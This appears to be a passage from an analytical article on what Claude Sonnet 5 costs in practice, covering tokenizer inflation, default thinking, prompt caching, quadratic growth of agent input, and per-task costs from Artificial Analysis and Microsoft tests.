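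Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026) found a ratio of 1.46 for the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Opus 4.7 in its apps, but only 1.08 for a 30-page PDF. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports tests by the developer Abhishek Ray, who found a ratio of 1.47 for technical documentation. Even that documentation would cost 2% less on Sonnet 5 than on Sonnet 4.6. Ray also found that the ratio was higher for code than for prose, the opposite of Willison's result, so a company should count tokens in its own texts before it relies on either.

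Willison called the new tokenizer "effectively a 30% price increase". That was correct for the prices planned for September, which matched Sonnet 4.6's, but it does not apply to the prices Anthropic charges now.

Sonnet 5's new tokenizer produces more tokens from the same text than Sonnet 4.6's, which reduces any saving from the lower price per token. Engadget's launch article was wrong to say that Sonnet 5 "takes advantage of a new tokenizer to offer greater efficiency" to heavy users of agents, since a more efficient tokenizer would produce fewer tokens.

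The tokenizer also affects comparisons with other models. Sonnet 5 costs twice as much per token as Haiku 4.5, which uses the old tokenizer, but about 2.6 times as much for the same text. Its per-token prices are directly comparable with those of Opus 4.7 and later Claude models, which share its tokenizer.

Sonnet 5 also fits less text within the same token limits. Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 both accept a context of a million tokens, but the same text takes 30% more tokens on Sonnet 5, so its context holds about 23% less text. Anthropic's *Migration guide* also warns that a limit on reply length may cut off an answer that would have fitted on Sonnet 4.6. The customer still pays for the incomplete answer, and pays again if the software repeats the request.

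### Thinking is on by default

Sonnet 4.6 reasons before it answers only if the developer requests it. Without that instruction, Sonnet 5 still uses what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much to reason, unless the developer explicitly disables it. A developer who changes only the model's name may therefore start paying for reasoning that Sonnet 4.6 did not do.

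In a short exchange, even a little reasoning can cancel the saving. A request with 1,000 input tokens and a 500-token reply costs $0.0105 on Sonnet 4.6. With 30% more tokens, the same text costs $0.0091 on Sonnet 5, a saving of $0.0014. That pays for 140 output tokens, or about 80 words, so the exchange costs more on Sonnet 5 if the model's reasoning is longer than that. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it costs $0.0191, or 82% more than on Sonnet 4.6.

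With a longer input, Sonnet 5 can use more reasoning tokens before the saving is gone. If the request contains documents that come to 100,000 tokens on Sonnet 4.6 and the reply is still 500 tokens, Sonnet 5 saves about 4.1 cents, enough for 4,100 tokens of reasoning.

Sonnet 5's default effort level is high, and lowering it reduces the amount of reasoning. Setting a fixed token budget for reasoning, an option Anthropic was already phasing out on Sonnet 4.6, causes an error on Sonnet 5. Developers can still cap a request's total output, but that cap covers both the reasoning and the answer. If they keep a cap they chose for Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off, the reasoning on Sonnet 5 may use up most of it and leave too little for the answer.

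Turning thinking off restores the saving on text but may reduce quality on difficult questions. The new default changes nothing for customers who already used thinking on Sonnet 4.6, and their bills depend on how much each model reasons.

### The Opus 4.7 precedent

In *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*, published soon after the launch, the technology news site The Decoder accused Anthropic of making its models more expensive with each generation while keeping its official prices the same. It argued that prices per token lose their meaning when the number of tokens keeps changing, and called on AI companies to state what a standard task costs instead.

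Its main precedent was Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic kept the prices of Opus 4.6, $5 for input and $25 for output, but the new tokenizer raised the cost of the same text. Ray found an average token ratio of 1.325 for typical material from Claude Code and estimated that an 80-turn coding session would cost between $7.86 and $8.76 instead of $6.65, or 18% to 32% more. The Decoder also cited Tokenomics, a website where visitors can compare a text's token counts on the two models. Across 483 submissions, the average increase was 37.4%.

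The Tokenomics figure measures the change for a fixed piece of text, but visitors chose what to submit. A customer's bill also depends on how much the model writes and how much of the input comes from the cache. Two studies of actual use found smaller increases. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville analysed more than a million requests from people who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. OpenRouter counts roughly four characters as one token for every model, which gave Summerville a constant measure of text length. For the same amount of text, Opus 4.7 used 32% to 45% more of Anthropic's tokens, but the cost rose by only 12% to 27% for most prompt lengths. For prompts under about 2,000 tokens, the cost fell by 1.6% because the typical reply was 62% shorter.

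Caching alone doesn't fully explain the difference, though Summerville attributed much of it to caching because most of the extra tokens in long prompts were cheap cache reads. If a tokenizer produces 33% more tokens from all text, it also produces 33% more cache reads, and the whole bill rises by 33%. The bill can rise by less only if something else also changes, such as the share of input that comes from the cache. The increases Summerville measured therefore reflect how people used the two models as well as the tokenizer.

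Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* found a similar result in data on 17,000 Claude Code users who made the same switch. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams' work, used a statistical model to adjust for differences in the amount and type of work. It estimated that costs rose 17% on average, and less for people whose use involved more thinking.

Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) reports that the independent testing firm spent about $4,406 running its benchmarks on Opus 4.7, 11% less than the $4,970 it spent on Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 generated 35% fewer output tokens, which more than made up for the tokenizer's effect on cost. The calculation ignored the discount for cached input, so it is weak evidence of what long agent sessions cost, since cached text can be a large part of their bill. The OpenRouter and Jellyfish figures are better evidence for ordinary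 users, and they support The Decoder's view that Opus 4.7 cost more in practice.

### Did Anthropic hide the increases?

Anthropic disclosed the change in its launch post, *Claude Opus 4.7*. The company said that the same input could produce up to 35% more tokens and that the model would think more at higher effort levels. It also said that the net effect on token use was favourable in its own coding test, and advised customers to measure the difference on their own work. This appeared in a section on switching models, well below the statement that the price was unchanged, and several measurements exceeded the range Anthropic gave. A customer who looked only at the price would have missed the increase, but it is too strong to say that Anthropic hid it.

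Anthropic again published the token range when it launched Sonnet 5. It also described the move from Sonnet 4.6 as "roughly cost-neutral", as quoted in a launch review by Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud spending. At the introductory price, this was accurate or even modest for the same text, which cost 10% to 33% less across that range of token counts. The price planned from September would have made it cost up to 35% more. The description also didn't account for thinking, which could easily outweigh the saving on a short request.

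The August decision removed the basis for The Decoder's complaint about Sonnet 5's tokenizer. The article compared Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15, prices Anthropic never charged for Sonnet 5. The lower price does not address The Decoder's other complaint, that Sonnet 5 takes more turns to finish a task.

Opus customers waited longer for a price cut, and it has not fully offset the tokenizer's increase in token count. Text that came to a million input tokens on Opus 4.6 cost $5. Opus 5.5 charges 20% less per token, but at 30% more tokens, the same text costs about $5.20 without caching.

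## Why does an agent use so many tokens?

An agent uses so many tokens because its software sends the whole history of the job to the model again at every turn. Each turn adds to that history, so the total input grows faster than the number of turns. Caching makes most of the repeated text cheap, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens. A long pause or a small change near the start of the prompt can also cause the repeated text to be charged at full price again.

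### How the input grows

An agent's first request contains its standing instructions, its tool definitions and the task. Call the length of this opening P tokens. If the model's reply and the result of its action add d tokens to the history, the second request has P + d tokens, the third has P + 2d, and request number N has P + (N − 1)d. Adding up all N requests gives:

total input = N × P + d × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = N × P + d × N(N − 1)/2

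The term N × P counts the opening, which the software sends every turn. The rest counts the history, since the software resends the d tokens from turn 1 in N − 1 later requests, those from turn 2 in N − 2, and so on.

If a session opens with 20,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, an agent sends 92,000 tokens in total over four turns, 3.45 million over 50 and 11.9 million over 100. Doubling the number of turns from 50 to 100 multiplies the input by 3.4. In a long session, the total rises roughly with the square of the number of turns.

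*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) derives the same formula and uses it to show that 1% more turns in a long session adds between 1% and 2% more input. The increase is larger when history makes up more of the input. In the 50-turn example, history makes up 71% of the input, and 1% more turns adds about 1.7%. According to *Agentic Context Management* (2026), if the software instead keeps the context at a fixed size, twice the turns need only twice the input. The agent then works without part of its history.

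*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracks this growth in a real coding session. The standing instructions and tool descriptions made up 99.7% of the input at the first turn, but by the end, history made up 84.3%. At turn 261, the model had 166,721 tokens of context and generated 151. On Sonnet 5, reading that context from the cache would cost 3.3 cents, and generating the output would cost 0.15 cents.

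### A 50-turn session on Sonnet 5

Suppose that the 2,000 tokens added at each turn consist of 500 tokens of output and 1,500 tokens of tool results. These values are realistic for everyday coding. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex for their own work. On Claude models, the context grew by an average of about 1,700 tokens per turn. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) calculates from the same data that the median session started with 19,000 tokens. It also analyses programming benchmarks, where the median session had 42 turns and added only about 350 tokens per turn.

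Over 50 turns, the agent sends 3.45 million input tokens and generates 25,000 output tokens. Without caching, the input costs $6.90 and the output $0.25, for a total of $7.15.

With caching, the agent writes the 20,000-token opening to the cache at turn 1. At turn 2 it sends 22,000 tokens. Anthropic charges the cache-read price for the first 20,000, which match the stored text, and the cache-write price for the 2,000 new ones. Every later turn works the same way. In total, the agent writes 118,000 tokens to the cache for $0.295 and reads 3.33 million for $0.666. With $0.25 for output, the session costs about $1.21, 83% less than without caching.

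| Turn | Cache reads | Cache writes | Output | Cost of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20,000 | 500 | 5.5 cents |
| 2 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 1.4 cents |
| 25 | 66,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 2.3 cents |
| 50 | 116,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 3.3 cents |
| 100 | 216,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 5.3 cents |

Turn 100 costs almost four times as much as turn 2, even though the agent does the same amount of new work in each. A 100-turn session costs about $3.38, which is 2.8 times as much as a 50-turn session. Caching lowers the price of the history, but its total volume still grows quadratically.

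The next table applies other prices to the same token counts. Sonnet 5.5 usually uses fewer tokens, so its actual cost would probably be even lower.

| Prices | 50 turns without caching | 50 turns with caching | 100 turns with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | $7.15 | $1.21 | $3.38 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $7.15 | $0.88 | $2.21 |
| Sonnet 5 at the cancelled September price | $10.73 | $1.82 | $5.07 |

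In the 50-turn session on Sonnet 5, cache reads make up 55% of the cost, cache writes 24% and output 21%. The split at list prices was similar in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, which ran on other models, mostly from the Opus and GPT-5 families. In those sessions, cache reads made up 59.5% of the cost, new input (including cache writes) 29.2% and output 11.2%.

Output costs more than its listed price because it becomes input on the next turn. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude's replies mostly come back as new input, which the software has to write to the cache. On Sonnet 5, a million tokens of output would cost $10 to generate and $2.50 to write to the cache. Output from turn 1 of a 50-turn session is also read from the cache 48 times, which adds $9.60 per million tokens and brings the total to $22.10, more than twice the listed price. By the same calculation, a tool result that arrives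 after turn 1 costs $12.10 per million tokens.

### What breaks the cache

These savings depend on each request beginning with exactly the same text as the one before and arriving before the five-minute cache expires. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the five minutes run from the start of a request, so if a reply takes four minutes, the next request has to start within about a minute of the reply ending.

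People cause most of the long pauses. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 97.5% of the input came from the cache when a turn followed a tool result, but only 84.4% when it followed a user message. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) analysed ten months of coding-agent use by six people and found that about 55% of the gaps between user turns in Claude Code were longer than five minutes.

If the user in the 50-turn session takes a ten-minute break before turn 26, the agent must write 70,000 tokens to the cache instead of reading 68,000 and writing 2,000. This adds 16 cents, or 13% of the session's cost. The same break before turn 50 would add 27 cents. The one-hour cache would last through either break, but its higher write price would add 18 cents to the session. It saves money if the user takes one break late in the session or several earlier ones.

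Chang and colleagues examined a day's use of a coding agent whose cache lasted five minutes. Of 35,037 sessions, 59.4% lost their cache at least once, and the researchers attributed 31.5% of the total cost to these losses. Zhu and colleagues estimated that keeping the cache through users' pauses would have cut costs by at most 12.8%. The estimates differ partly because avoiding a cache rewrite saves less than the rewrite costs, since cache reads still cost money. The groups also studied different users and tools.

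According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, the tool uses a one-hour cache for a subscriber's main conversation. It switches to a five-minute cache when the subscriber starts paying with usage credits. API customers get the five-minute cache unless they change the setting.

Changing the text can break the cache even without a pause. Each request lists the tool definitions first, then the standing instructions, then the messages, and a change at any point prevents the cache from being used for anything after it. Adding a message at the end leaves the existing cache intact, but editing a tool definition normally invalidates all of it. Switching models mid-session also invalidates the whole cache, as does changing Sonnet 5's effort level in Claude Code, though Sonnet 5.5 normally keeps its cache when the effort level changes.

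A common mistake is to put the current time in the standing instructions. If the time changes at every turn and comes at the start of the prompt, nothing after it matches the stored text. The developer then pays to write the prompt to the cache at every turn, but the software never reads it back. The 50-turn session would cost $8.88, compared with $7.15 without caching.

An agent still works when caching fails, so developers may not notice. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. Of these, 108 (90%) caused no error. In 86 of the 108, the only signs were a higher bill or slower replies, and in the other 22 the software misreported how much it had cached. One agent rebuilt its instructions in a different form at every turn, which raised costs by about 75%. The most common cause was a check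 for particular model names, which left caching off for new or renamed models. A team that moves an agent to a newly released model therefore needs to check that caching still works.

Experiments confirm that caching saves a lot of money when it works. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answered research questions by searching the web, with 40 sessions for each setting. Caching cut the cost by 78% to 79% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 28% to 81% across all four models and three caching methods.

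They also found that caching only the standing instructions saved about as much as caching everything. That result depends on their instructions being long, at 10,000 tokens, compared with the history. In the 50-turn session, caching only the 20,000-token opening would leave 2.45 million tokens of history at full price. The session would cost $5.40, a saving of 25% instead of 83%.

### Tools, web pages and sub-agents

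Tool definitions take up part of the opening even when the agent never uses the tools. On Sonnet 5, an agent with any tools receives 354 tokens of general instructions for using them. Anthropic's tool for running commands adds 325 tokens and its text editor adds 974, so a simple coding agent starts with about 1,650 tokens of tool text. According to Anthropic, the tools for operating a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard take about 4,590 tokens, including the general instructions, and those for controlling a web browser take about 6,670. Over 50 turns, the browser tool definitions cost about 8 cents with caching and 67 cents without it.

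Fetched pages usually cost more than their length suggests because they stay in the history. If the agent fetches an average web page in the first of 50 turns, the page's cost grows from half a cent to about 3 cents by the end. A research paper of 125,000 tokens costs about $1.51 over the session, more than all the other tokens combined.

An agent that operates a screen also needs screenshots, which Anthropic bills as image input. Chang and colleagues tested a web agent that could receive a page as a text outline of its elements, HTML code or a screenshot. Sending all three instead of only the outline multiplied the input per turn by 4.8. Screenshots can also invalidate part of the cache. When a request would contain too many images, Claude Code removes a batch of the oldest ones, and everything after the earliest removed image then counts as new input.

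Retries add whole turns. When a command fails, the failed attempt, the error message and the correction all stay in the history. Adding five turns (10%) to the 50-turn session would raise its cost by 14%, from $1.21 to $1.38.

Some agents give parts of a job to separate agents, called sub-agents. In Claude Code, a sub-agent has its own instructions and tools, so its first request cannot use the main agent's cache. Writing a 20,000-token opening to a new cache costs 5 cents on Sonnet 5. However, a sub-agent starts with a short history and does not add its full history to the main conversation. Two separate 25-turn sessions cost $1.00 in total, compared with $1.21 for one 50-turn session. Sub-agents can save money if they divide the work with little overlap, but they cost more if each has to read the same files.

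When the history gets too long, the software may have the model replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 compactions, which used an average of 176,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens each. On Sonnet 5, a compaction of that size would cost about 8.5 cents if the history was still in the cache and 40 cents if the cache had expired.

### How much agents use in practice

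*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) is a detailed study of token use by coding agents. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software, each with the code and tests to check a solution. Eight models attempted every problem four times, using the same agent software, OpenHands. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and two open-weight Chinese models, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. The study predates Sonnet 5. The formula for input growth applies to any model in such a loop, but Sonnet 5 may take a quite different number of turns.

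On average, an agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about a piece of code, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat of several exchanges about code. Repairing a program is a bigger job than answering a question about one, so these ratios do not measure how much agents waste. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to input. They call the growth in input exponential, but resending an accumulating history makes it quadratic.

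The 50-turn session on Sonnet 5 uses about 2,300 times as many tokens as a single exchange with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. It costs only about 170 times as much ($1.21 compared with $0.007), because most of an agent's tokens are cheap cache reads.

Bai and colleagues divided each Claude Sonnet 4.5 run into five phases, from setting up to finishing. Cache reads were the largest expense in every phase, even though output cost 50 times as much per token at Anthropic's list prices (the paper gives a ratio of about 80). In one run they followed turn by turn, the cost of cache reads rose steadily, while sudden increases in cost came from new material, such as a file the agent opened, a test result or a script it wrote.

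Input also dominates in everyday use. *CacheWise* (2026) found that the ratio of input to output tokens was about 21 times as high in Claude Code sessions as in chatbot conversations. Zhang and Cao found that 94.1% of input tokens came from the cache, and Zhu and colleagues found 95.7%. The figure for the 50-turn session is 96.6%.

### The same task can cost twice as much

Token use varied widely in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The most expensive problem took about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest. Even when a model attempted the same problem four times, its most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

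Quadratic growth helps explain this spread because it magnifies differences in the number of turns. On Sonnet 5, a session like the one above would cost almost twice as much with 80 turns as with 50. The effect is even clearer in Zhu and colleagues' data, where the median session cost $0.61 but the average was $9.70 because a few very long sessions cost more than $100 each.

Experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer correlated only weakly with token use. Of the problems they expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take more than an hour.

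Using more tokens did not reliably produce better results. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. The expensive runs reopened and re-edited the same files much more often. A high cost is therefore not a sign of careful work, but these results don't prove that the extra tokens were useless. An agent may run for longer because it is already in trouble, and stopping it earlier would not have solved the problem.

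Models also differed in how many tokens they used for the same work. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The ranking stayed much the same on the 230 problems that every model solved, so the difference was not simply due to some models attempting harder problems. On the 100 problems that every model failed, the models generally used more tokens than on the ones they solved. The increase was less than half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise when they can't solve a task and stop.

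Bai and colleagues also tested whether agents could predict their own token use. Before starting work, each agent could explore the code and run the existing tests, and then had to estimate its input and output tokens. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39 (1 would mean a perfect linear relationship), for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Even those estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation in output token use.

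All eight models tended to underestimate their token use, especially for input. For Sonnet 4.5, predicting the cost of a task cost about a third as much as doing it. For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the prediction cost more than twice as much as the task. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task, but they were only moderately accurate. Such estimates may help identify unusually expensive tasks in advance, but they are too inaccurate to use as price quotes.

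## What does a finished task cost on Sonnet 5?

At today's prices, Sonnet 5 at its highest effort level costs about $1.53 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. In a smaller Microsoft test of everyday developer work, an attempt cost $0.47 on average for one kind of work and $2.01 for the other. Sonnet 5 used far more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 in both evaluations. This made it the more expensive model on the index and in one of Microsoft's two kinds of work, despite its lower price per token.

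### The Artificial Analysis evaluation

Artificial Analysis tested Sonnet 5 before its release and published the results on launch day, 30 June. The firm wrote that it had "supported Anthropic" in the evaluation but did not say whether Anthropic paid for it. The cost findings were unflattering to Anthropic, so the arrangement does not seem to have skewed them in the company's favour.

The firm ran the model at max effort and priced its tokens at $3 and $15, the rates then planned for September. The Decoder took the costs of the two older models in this table from the firm's launch chart.

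| Model | Index score | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | $3 and $15 | about $1.20 |
| Sonnet 5 | 53 | $3 and $15 | $2.29 |
| Opus 4.8 | 56 | $5 and $25 | about $1.97 |

At these prices, Sonnet 5 cost 16% more per task than Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8's price per token was two thirds higher. Sonnet 5 also cost nearly twice as much per task as Sonnet 4.6, which had the same price per token.

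Artificial Analysis attributed the increase over Sonnet 4.6 entirely to token use. Sonnet 5 generated about 40% more output tokens per task. It also took about three times as many turns on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two benchmarks in which an agent produces professional documents and other files.

The 40% increase in output tokens explains only part of the 91% increase in the bill. At equal prices, it raises the cost of output by only 40%, so the cost of input must have at least roughly doubled. If output made up half of Sonnet 4.6's bill, input costs would have had to grow 2.4-fold. Such growth would be expected if the agent takes more turns and resends its history at each one. Much of the extra output may come from the new tokenizer. If the same text takes 30% more tokens, 40% more tokens is only about 8% more text.

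The additional work improved the results. Sonnet 5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on both knowledge-work benchmarks, and it beat Sonnet 4.6 by 9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 10 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Opus 4.8 still scored higher on the benchmarks that depend most on reasoning and factual knowledge. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Sonnet 5 scored 17%, 14 points above Sonnet 4.6 but below Opus 4.8.

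### How the average is built

The $2.29 figure averages very different kinds of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of its index two weeks before the launch and gave half of the weight to three agent benchmarks: GDPval-AA (20%), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%) and a set of banking tasks (14%). Most of the other half consists of questions on subjects from general knowledge to physics, which a model answers without a long series of actions.

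According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm multiplies the tokens of each type by their price, works out the average cost of a task in each benchmark, and weights these averages in the same way as the scores:

cost per task = sum over all benchmarks of (benchmark's weight × average cost of one of its tasks)

The weights make a large difference. If an index had two equally weighted benchmarks, one with 200 agent tasks at $5 each and the other with 3,000 short questions at 2 cents each, the weighted average would be $2.51. Dividing the total cost by the number of tasks would give 33 cents, because most of the tasks are short questions. The June announcement described this simpler calculation, but the firm's current definition uses the weights. With either method, few individual tasks would cost close to the average.

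The $2.29 average also includes tasks the model failed. Dividing it by the index score doesn't give the cost of a successful task, because the score isn't a success rate. The index's largest component, GDPval-AA, rates each model by comparing its documents with those of other models.

### The result at the current price

At $2 and $10, the launch result of $2.29 per task falls by a third, to $1.53. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), published on 24 July, lists the same figure for Sonnet 5 and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. At those prices, Sonnet 5 was 60% cheaper than Opus 4.8 per token but 15% cheaper per task.

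After the price cut, Sonnet 5 cost less per task than Opus 4.8 but still about a quarter more than Sonnet 4.6. The exact gap with Sonnet 4.6 is uncertain because its $1.20 figure comes from a chart, and the firm described the launch result as a twofold increase, which would put Sonnet 4.6 slightly lower.

Differences in token use can also outweigh price differences between companies' models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model priced at $3 and $15 per million tokens, cost $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). It cost 39% less per task than Sonnet 5 and scored four points higher.

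Artificial Analysis's page on Sonnet 5 also lists a blended price of $1.54, which is easy to mistake for the model's cost per task. The blended price is for a million tokens, assuming 70% are cache reads, 20% fresh input and 10% output (0.7 × $0.20 + 0.2 × $2 + 0.1 × $10). The two figures are within a cent of each other only by coincidence.

### Why the figure for Opus 4.8 changed

Artificial Analysis gave three different costs for Opus 4.8 within five weeks, although Anthropic did not change the model's price.

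| Model | 16 June | 30 June | 17 July | 24 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $1.78 | about $1.97 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Sonnet 5 | – | $2.29 | – | $1.53 |
| Fable 5 | $3.25 | – | $2.75 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.99 | – | $0.99 | – |

A new version of the index cannot be the reason, because version 4.1 was in use throughout. Artificial Analysis (2026) did not announce the next update until 6 August.

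The most likely cause is caching. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm combines the original test's token counts with live measurements of how often each model's input normally comes from the cache, rather than using the share that was cached during the test. A model's cost per task can therefore change without a new test.

A small change in caching would be enough to make the 17-cent difference between $1.97 and $1.80. On Opus 4.8, charging 38,000 tokens per task as cache reads instead of fresh input saves that amount. The 50-turn session described earlier sends about 90 times that many input tokens.

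Artificial Analysis has not confirmed this explanation, and the other models' costs fit it only loosely. Sonnet 5's cost fell by exactly the amount of the price cut and GPT-5.5's did not change, so any change in caching affected only some models. Fable 5 became cheaper, but its GDPval-AA score changed in the same period, which suggests that Artificial Analysis may have retested it.

The launch figure for Opus 4.8, $1.97, now looks like the unusual one. With the July figure of $1.80, Sonnet 5 would have cost 27% more than Opus 4.8 at the planned September price, a wider gap than the launch coverage reported. At the current price, Sonnet 5 costs 15% less than Opus 4.8 with the July figure and 22% less with the launch figure. A difference of 5% or 10% between two models in this ranking means little if one model's figure can change that much in two weeks.

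### How far max effort resembles ordinary use

Most users don't run Sonnet 5 at max effort. The default level is high, two steps below max, with xhigh in between. Artificial Analysis measured the wait for the first word of an answer through Anthropic's API. It was 118 seconds at max, 19 at xhigh, 11 at high and about 2 at medium. Few people would accept a two-minute wait for an ordinary question, though the delay matters less for an agent that works unattended.

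Sonnet 5 also took about six times as many turns at max effort as at low on GDPval-AA. The $1.53 is therefore close to the most the model costs on this kind of work, and customers who keep the default effort probably pay considerably less for somewhat weaker results. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Low)の知能、性能、料金の分析* gives $0.51 per task at low effort, on a later version of the index with partly different tasks.

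The launch evaluation also doesn't show how the two Sonnet models compare at lower effort settings. Anthropic published its own charts of cost against performance at each effort level for two benchmarks, BrowseComp, which tests web research, and OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of a computer's screen and keyboard. Anthropic called Sonnet 5 "a strict improvement" over Sonnet 4.6 on these charts and reported much better cost efficiency at medium effort. This doesn't contradict the Artificial Analysis result, because a model can be more economical at medium effort and still cost more at max, where it works for longer.

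However, Anthropic chose both benchmarks, and it replaced the BrowseComp chart on launch day because the first version used a simpler method that understated Sonnet 5's performance. In the corrected chart, the model has a generous budget of 10 million tokens. Using all of it would cost at least $2, even if every token were a cache read.

### Microsoft's comparison

A Microsoft team tested both Sonnet models in conditions closer to ordinary use and reported the results in *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (6 July 2026), by the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz. The team used GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, in a popular code editor and priced the tokens at Copilot's rates, which for Sonnet 5 match Anthropic's current prices. Mastykarz told a reader that both models ran at their default reasoning level.

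The test had 15 scenarios, and each model attempted each one five times, for 150 runs in total. In 12 scenarios, the agent had to design a system for Microsoft's cloud service using Microsoft's documentation. In the other three, it had to upgrade a project built with SharePoint Framework, a toolkit for extending Microsoft's SharePoint websites. A language model graded each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria.

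| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: average cost per run | $0.54 | $0.47 |
| Architecture: completion | 75% | 75% |
| Architecture: quality | 90% | 78% |
| Code upgrades: average cost per run | $0.55 | $2.01 |
| Code upgrades: completion | 60% | 100% |
| Code upgrades: correct configuration | 0% | 0% |

Microsoft describes the completion criterion as whether the agent attempted the right task at all, so a run could pass with much of the work undone. The quality score measures whether the output followed established conventions, and covers only the nine architecture scenarios in which both models produced something usable.

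Sonnet 5 cost 3.7 times as much as Sonnet 4.6 on code upgrades. On architecture work, it cost about an eighth less, but its output was worse.

### Twelve times the tokens for a smaller bill

The architecture result seems contradictory because Sonnet 5's median token use was 12 times as high as Sonnet 4.6's, but its average cost was lower. Microsoft says the increase was "moderate enough for the discount to win out". That cannot be right for a twelvefold increase, because a price cut of one third offsets at most 50% more tokens if the mix of tokens stays the same.

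Part of the answer must be that the mix of tokens changed, because additional turns mostly add cheap cache reads. The invented example below uses token totals similar to those Microsoft reported and leaves out any charge for cache writes.

| | Fresh input | Cache reads | Output | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 25,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 15.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5 | 25,000 | 330,000 | 5,000 | 360,000 | 16.6 cents |

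Sonnet 5 uses 12 times as many tokens here and costs 11% more.

The comparison also mixes two statistics. Microsoft reported the median number of tokens but the average cost, and a few expensive runs can raise an average without changing the median much. Most of Sonnet 4.6's runs on straightforward architecture tasks used between 14,000 and 45,000 tokens. A 45,000-token run would cost 13.5 cents if every token were fresh input, and would reach the $0.54 average only if most of the tokens were output. A few very expensive runs probably raised the average, and Microsoft does mention occasional outliers. If nine runs cost 15 cents each and a tenth costs $4, the average is about 54 cents.

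Both effects probably contributed. Microsoft did not publish the costs of individual runs or the number of tokens of each type, so the size of each effect is unknown. The average is the more useful statistic for budgeting because it determines the total bill.

### What one run can do to an average

Sonnet 5's token use was also hard to predict. In one scenario, designing a system to analyse data from connected devices, one run used 16,000 tokens and another with the same prompt used 6.6 million, more than 400 times as many. The difference in cost was smaller but still large. On Sonnet 5, 16,000 tokens cost at most 16 cents, if all are output, and 6.6 million cost at least $1.32, if all are cache reads.

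An even longer run affects the test's best-known result. In one code upgrade, Sonnet 5 used 69 million tokens, searched the web extensively and found migration steps missing from the documentation. It met 21 of the 30 criteria. Those tokens would cost $13.80 even if they were all billed as cache reads, the lowest rate. All 15 of Sonnet 5's upgrade runs together cost about $30, so this run accounted for at least 46% of the total.

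The other 14 runs cost at most $1.17 each on average, or about twice as much as Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet 5 would probably still cost more on these upgrades without the one expensive run, but the factor of 3.7 depends heavily on it. A company has to pay for such runs, so it shouldn't dismiss them as flukes, and it would need many more than 15 runs to learn how often they happen.

### What five runs per scenario can show

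Five runs are enough to detect a very large difference. When the prompt was to upgrade a project from version 1.21.1 to 1.22.0, Sonnet 4.6 failed all five times because it chose 1.22.1, which it had found in Microsoft's documentation. Sonnet 5 chose the requested version every time. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

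Smaller differences are much less certain. Microsoft's main example of Sonnet 5's lower quality is the connected-devices scenario, in which Sonnet 4.6 met the quality standard in four runs out of five and Sonnet 5 in one. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about a fifth of the time. Better evidence is that Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Sonnet 5 in eight of the nine scenarios, though Microsoft doesn't state how many of those eight were ties.

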